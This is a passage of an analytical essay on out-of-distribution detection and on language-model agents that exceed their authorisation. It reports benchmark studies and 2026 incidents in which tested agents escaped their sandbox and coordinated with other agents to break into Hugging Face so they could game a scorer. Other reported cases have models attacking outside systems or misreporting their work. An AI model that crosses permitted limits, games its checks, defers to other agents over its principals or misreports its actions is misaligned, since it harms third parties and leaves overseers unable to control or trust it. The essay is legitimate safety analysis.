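Even the highest of these thresholds gives about 270 false alarms for each unfamiliar image it catches. A car that processed ten images a second would have a false alarm every ten seconds on average, so it could not stop for each one. Engineers can require several alarms in a row before the car responds, but then it reacts later. A detector with a better score would separate familiar and unfamiliar images more widely, but how widely depends on what the unfamiliar images look like, which the designers do not know.

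Whether software can learn to do this at all is partly a mathematical question. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended work they had presented at a conference in 2022. They consider a learner that sees only familiar examples and must find a rule that classifies familiar inputs correctly and flags the rest. If a share α of the inputs in use is unfamiliar, the learner can succeed only if

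lowest error on the mixture = (1 − α) × lowest error on familiar inputs + α × lowest error on unfamiliar inputs.

The two terms on the right may use different rules, but on the left a single rule must do as well as both. The condition is necessary because the learner's training data do not depend on α, so the rule it picks must be nearly the best for every mixture.

The condition fails when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. For example, a grey blur might be a familiar lorry or an object nobody has considered. A rule that flags everything makes no errors on unfamiliar inputs, and a good classifier may make none on familiar ones, in which case the right side of the equation is zero. But any single rule must either flag the blur or not, and it will sometimes be wrong, however much training data is added.

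Fang and colleagues prove several impossibility results of this kind, but add that some of the conditions the results depend on may not hold in practice. The results are much less likely to apply to a camera above a conveyor belt of biscuits, where a stray bolt looks nothing like a biscuit, than to a camera on a city street.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, think the earlier theory is too pessimistic, since detectors work reasonably well in practice. They distinguish between uniform learnability, where the same number of training examples is enough for every case the theory allows, and non-uniform learnability, where the number may differ from case to case. Several of the negative results become positive if only non-uniform learnability, the weaker requirement, is needed. This is an improvement, but an engineer who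 does not know which case applies does not know how much data is enough.

A good detector may still miss the kind of shift that fooled the CoinRun agent. The agent had seen each object in the altered levels thousands of times, and only the arrangement was new. A lorry that hides a police officer is also a new arrangement of familiar objects. A detector that looks for strange objects would probably raise no alarm in either case.

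### Do language-model agents keep to their limits?

It is hard to say which settings are unfamiliar to an agent built on a language model, because the model has learned from an enormous amount of text and outsiders seldom know what else its developers trained it on. Researchers have instead varied the pressures on an agent, or how they present its options, and counted how often it goes beyond what its user authorised.

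*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) develops 44 real cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions into 286 tasks in areas such as office work, travel and finance. In one, a user asks the agent to find the cause of a programming error and to consult an online forum. The agent finds the correct fix but also uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code. Such unauthorized actions are technically possible, but the agent can complete every task without them. The agent can also ask a simulated user for permission, which is refused for anything beyond the assignment.

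The study ran each task with four models at two levels of reasoning effort, in three software frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of them. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model, effort and framework. More reasoning hardly changed the average, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high. The agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%), perhaps because developers have trained them more to resist attacks.

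These figures do not measure how often agents misbehave in everyday use, because the researchers started from known cases of misbehaviour. They also do not show whether agents do worse as tasks get further from their training. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs when they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% when they did not. This fits the idea that asking a person is a good fallback, but the agents that chose to ask may also have been more careful in other ways.

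More capable agents are not reliably better at keeping to stated limits. *ScopeBench* (2026) tested agents that look for security holes, first without limits and then separately with a list of permitted targets. Without limits, the models solved between 12.2% and 81.1% of the problems, but models with almost equal scores differed significantly in how well they kept to the list. The study also found 331 violations in runs where the agent never submitted an answer, which a check of submitted answers alone would have missed.

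The most informative experiment held the task and the permissions fixed. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, had two copies of a model each prepare a software release on shared machines before a deadline. Each agent's written assignment covered only its own release, but the system would also let it cancel the other agent's work. Kanchi varied whether the agent's reward depended on beating the other, whether a list of possible actions included interfering with the other's work, and whether the consequence of interfering was stated. When interference was not on the list, no agent interfered, although the tool for it was always available. When it was on the list, the number of runs with interference, out of 52, depended on the other two conditions:

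| Reward | Consequence stated | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the agent's own result | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| For the agent's own result | Yes | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| For beating the other agent | No | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| For beating the other agent | Yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

By the rule of three, a tester who saw no interference in 52 runs could claim with 95% confidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5 interferes less than 6% of the time. That claim would have been correct for the test conditions, but the model interfered every time in the last row, where only the reward and a few lines of text were different.

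Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, never interfered in 100 runs of the same kind, so developers can evidently train agents to avoid this behavior. But they declined mostly because of the harm to the other agent, and less often because the work was not theirs. An agent that respects limits only where it sees harm may still overstep when it sees none. Zhang and colleagues found violations about as often when the forbidden action did no direct harm (20.8%) as when it did (17.9%). Kanchi worked alone and used two simulated workplaces, so other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the exact rates.

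Two assessments of the same OpenAI models disagree about which one more often exceeds its authorisation. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time in one test and that the newer GPT-6 Astra never did, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the security company Socket. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in simulations by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), Astra completed an unauthorised attack on software that other people depend on in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Astra sometimes carried on after AISI had told it that anything not listed was out of scope.

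AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation. Even so, a company that relied on OpenAI's test alone would have concluded that the newer model was safer in this respect.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on how well they could exploit security holes also went beyond their limits on real computer systems. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. The agents got around both restrictions and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

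OpenAI gave three outside investigators access to more than a thousand records of what the agents did and wrote. Two were from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. These agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could pass tasks they could not solve. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined anyway.

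At the height of the attack, over 90% of the agents active on the board took part. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never used the board. Those that did had usually received an impossible task and had already started looking for a way to cheat, so the figure is weaker evidence about agents in general than it seems. Some agents refused to take part once they saw what the others were doing.

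The attack was pointless even as a way to cheat. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents already had an answer the scorer would accept. They had read about a stricter version of the scorer that also checked how an agent had found its answer, but OpenAI's version did not.

Anthropic disclosed the same month that its Claude models had compromised three outside organisations during misconfigured security evaluations. Kanchi recounts that the models reached real systems they had been told were out of reach, and Anthropic said they had wrongly treated everything they could access as part of the exercise. AISI had a similar problem in its own tests between 25 and 28 July. According to a technical paper that the programmer Willison quotes on his blog, AISI found 19 instances of unauthorised action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two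 security exercises, some aimed at real people. None succeeded, and AISI is unsure how far the model recognised that the people were real.

OpenAI tightened its controls, but in September another agent bypassed a network restriction during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Carlucci and colleagues had described the danger of a stop command that works but comes late in their hazard analysis of a coding agent. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models until it had more precautions in place.

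Later that month, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes carried on without asking for permission, used outside tools when it was unsafe to do so, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become less likely to leave a task unfinished. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance pushing through obstacles with staying within limits. The company plans to investigate why the model got worse at staying within limits.

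An independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had used two Hugging Face accounts to probe Hugging Face's servers as early as 13 May, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. OpenAI had disclosed part of this, but the researchers who reviewed the evidence said the probing went further than OpenAI's public report described. California's attorney general is investigating the break-in, according to Kanchi's November paper.

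### Faults of set-up, or limits that did not carry over?

On one reading, these incidents came from faults that ordinary engineering would have caught. Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI's technical report. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and its creators had already said that some tasks might be impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

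OpenAI also had warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about activity in the test environment, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of a shared service. They made repairs, and testing resumed two days later. This resembles the history of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, where people had found the weakness beforehand but did not deal with it in time. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of models in many of its training runs, but not in this test. It says that the monitoring system it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

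This reading explains why the agents succeeded, and why the harm happened in tests instead of in products with more safeguards. It fits Anthropic's case best. If the models really thought everything they could reach was part of the exercise, they were mistaken, and a correctly configured network would have prevented the harm whatever they believed.

The social scientist Hannes Cools argued in The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026) that switching off safeguards was "a human decision" and that the system had followed its instructions. He is right about the safeguards, but their absence does not explain why OpenAI's agents tried to break into another company. Wijk and colleagues found that the instructions told each agent to use only one specified weakness in its target and warned that it would fail if it used another approach. Breaking into another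 company was not part of the assignment, as many of the agents wrote.

The other reading is that the agents' respect for limits did not carry over to a setting their makers had not considered. OpenAI also gives this some support. It had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes they began improvising other channels as a result of that training. The message board then put the agents outside their normal training conditions. One agent recognised that an action on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised and paused, but went ahead after another agent posted its approval. It had apparently learned to cooperate with other agents without learning whose permission counted. Similarly, the CoinRun agent had learned to go right but not to look for the coin.

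This explains why agents could state a limit and then cross it, and why the same model can look obedient in one test and reckless in another. It also fits the case of GPT-6.1 Astra better than a setup fault does, because OpenAI attributed the problem to the model's conduct.

But the comparison with CoinRun is limited, because the reward in CoinRun was correct on every training level, whereas OpenAI found that some of its training had rewarded agents for cheating. In one case, an agent told to recreate a piece of software gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward. Attempts to probe beyond the permitted environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the break-in. To that extent, the agents had learned to ignore limits during training, rather than failing to observe them only in an unfamiliar setting.

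Rewarding the wrong behaviour is also a set-up fault, but in the training rather than the test. OpenAI found these cases by rechecking its records with better monitors, so it could have found at least some of them earlier. It concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. That seems right, because the agents attempted the attack as a result of what they had learned, and faults in the test environment let it succeed.

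Researchers could separate the causes further by removing the suspected faults one at a time and counting all attempts to cross a limit, including failed ones. They might run the same agents on impossible and solvable tasks, and with minimal instructions and the instructions OpenAI gives its products. If the attempts disappeared once every task was solvable, the impossible tasks would be the main cause. If agents still tried to get out when their tasks were solvable, fixing the tasks would not be enough to stop them.

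OpenAI has done part of this. In a later evaluation, the agents attacked the surrounding systems less often when they ran with ChatGPT's software and instructions, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. This shows that a good set-up can suppress the behaviour, but OpenAI changed the software and the instructions together, so it is unclear which change mattered. The agents would also have behaved this way if they respected limits only in the settings where their makers had trained them to. A fairer test would use instructions and surroundings that differ from both the faulty evaluation and the normal product.

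Training records would also help. If agents rarely crossed limits in training and often did so only in new settings, their respect for limits failed to carry over. But the developers trained them to cross limits if they did so often in training and were rewarded for it. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations into whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. The agreement between OpenAI and the outside investigators did not cover those questions, so the evidence about training comes from OpenAI alone.

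*The Missing Boundary* (2026) proposes another possible cause, which is that an agent can keep its goal but lose the restrictions on how to pursue it. On long tasks, software summarizes the record of earlier work to save space, and the summary may leave out a restriction. The paper sets out paired experiments that differ only in whether the restriction is lost. If lost restrictions were the main cause, engineers could fix the problem by copying the restrictions into every summary. But this cannot explain most of what happened at Hugging Face, where many agents still referred to the restrictions as they broke them.

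OpenAI is now training its models to stop when a task is broken, to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents and to keep to their original permissions when they find new tools or passwords. The best test of this training would be situations that outsiders devise and keep secret from the trainers. If violations fell about as much there as in OpenAI's own tests, respect for limits would have carried over to new situations, much as the CoinRun agent learned to find coins anywhere after training with them in a fifth of the level. The test would have to use newer models, because on 25 July OpenAI shut down the model behind most of the break-in, before the outside investigators could question it.
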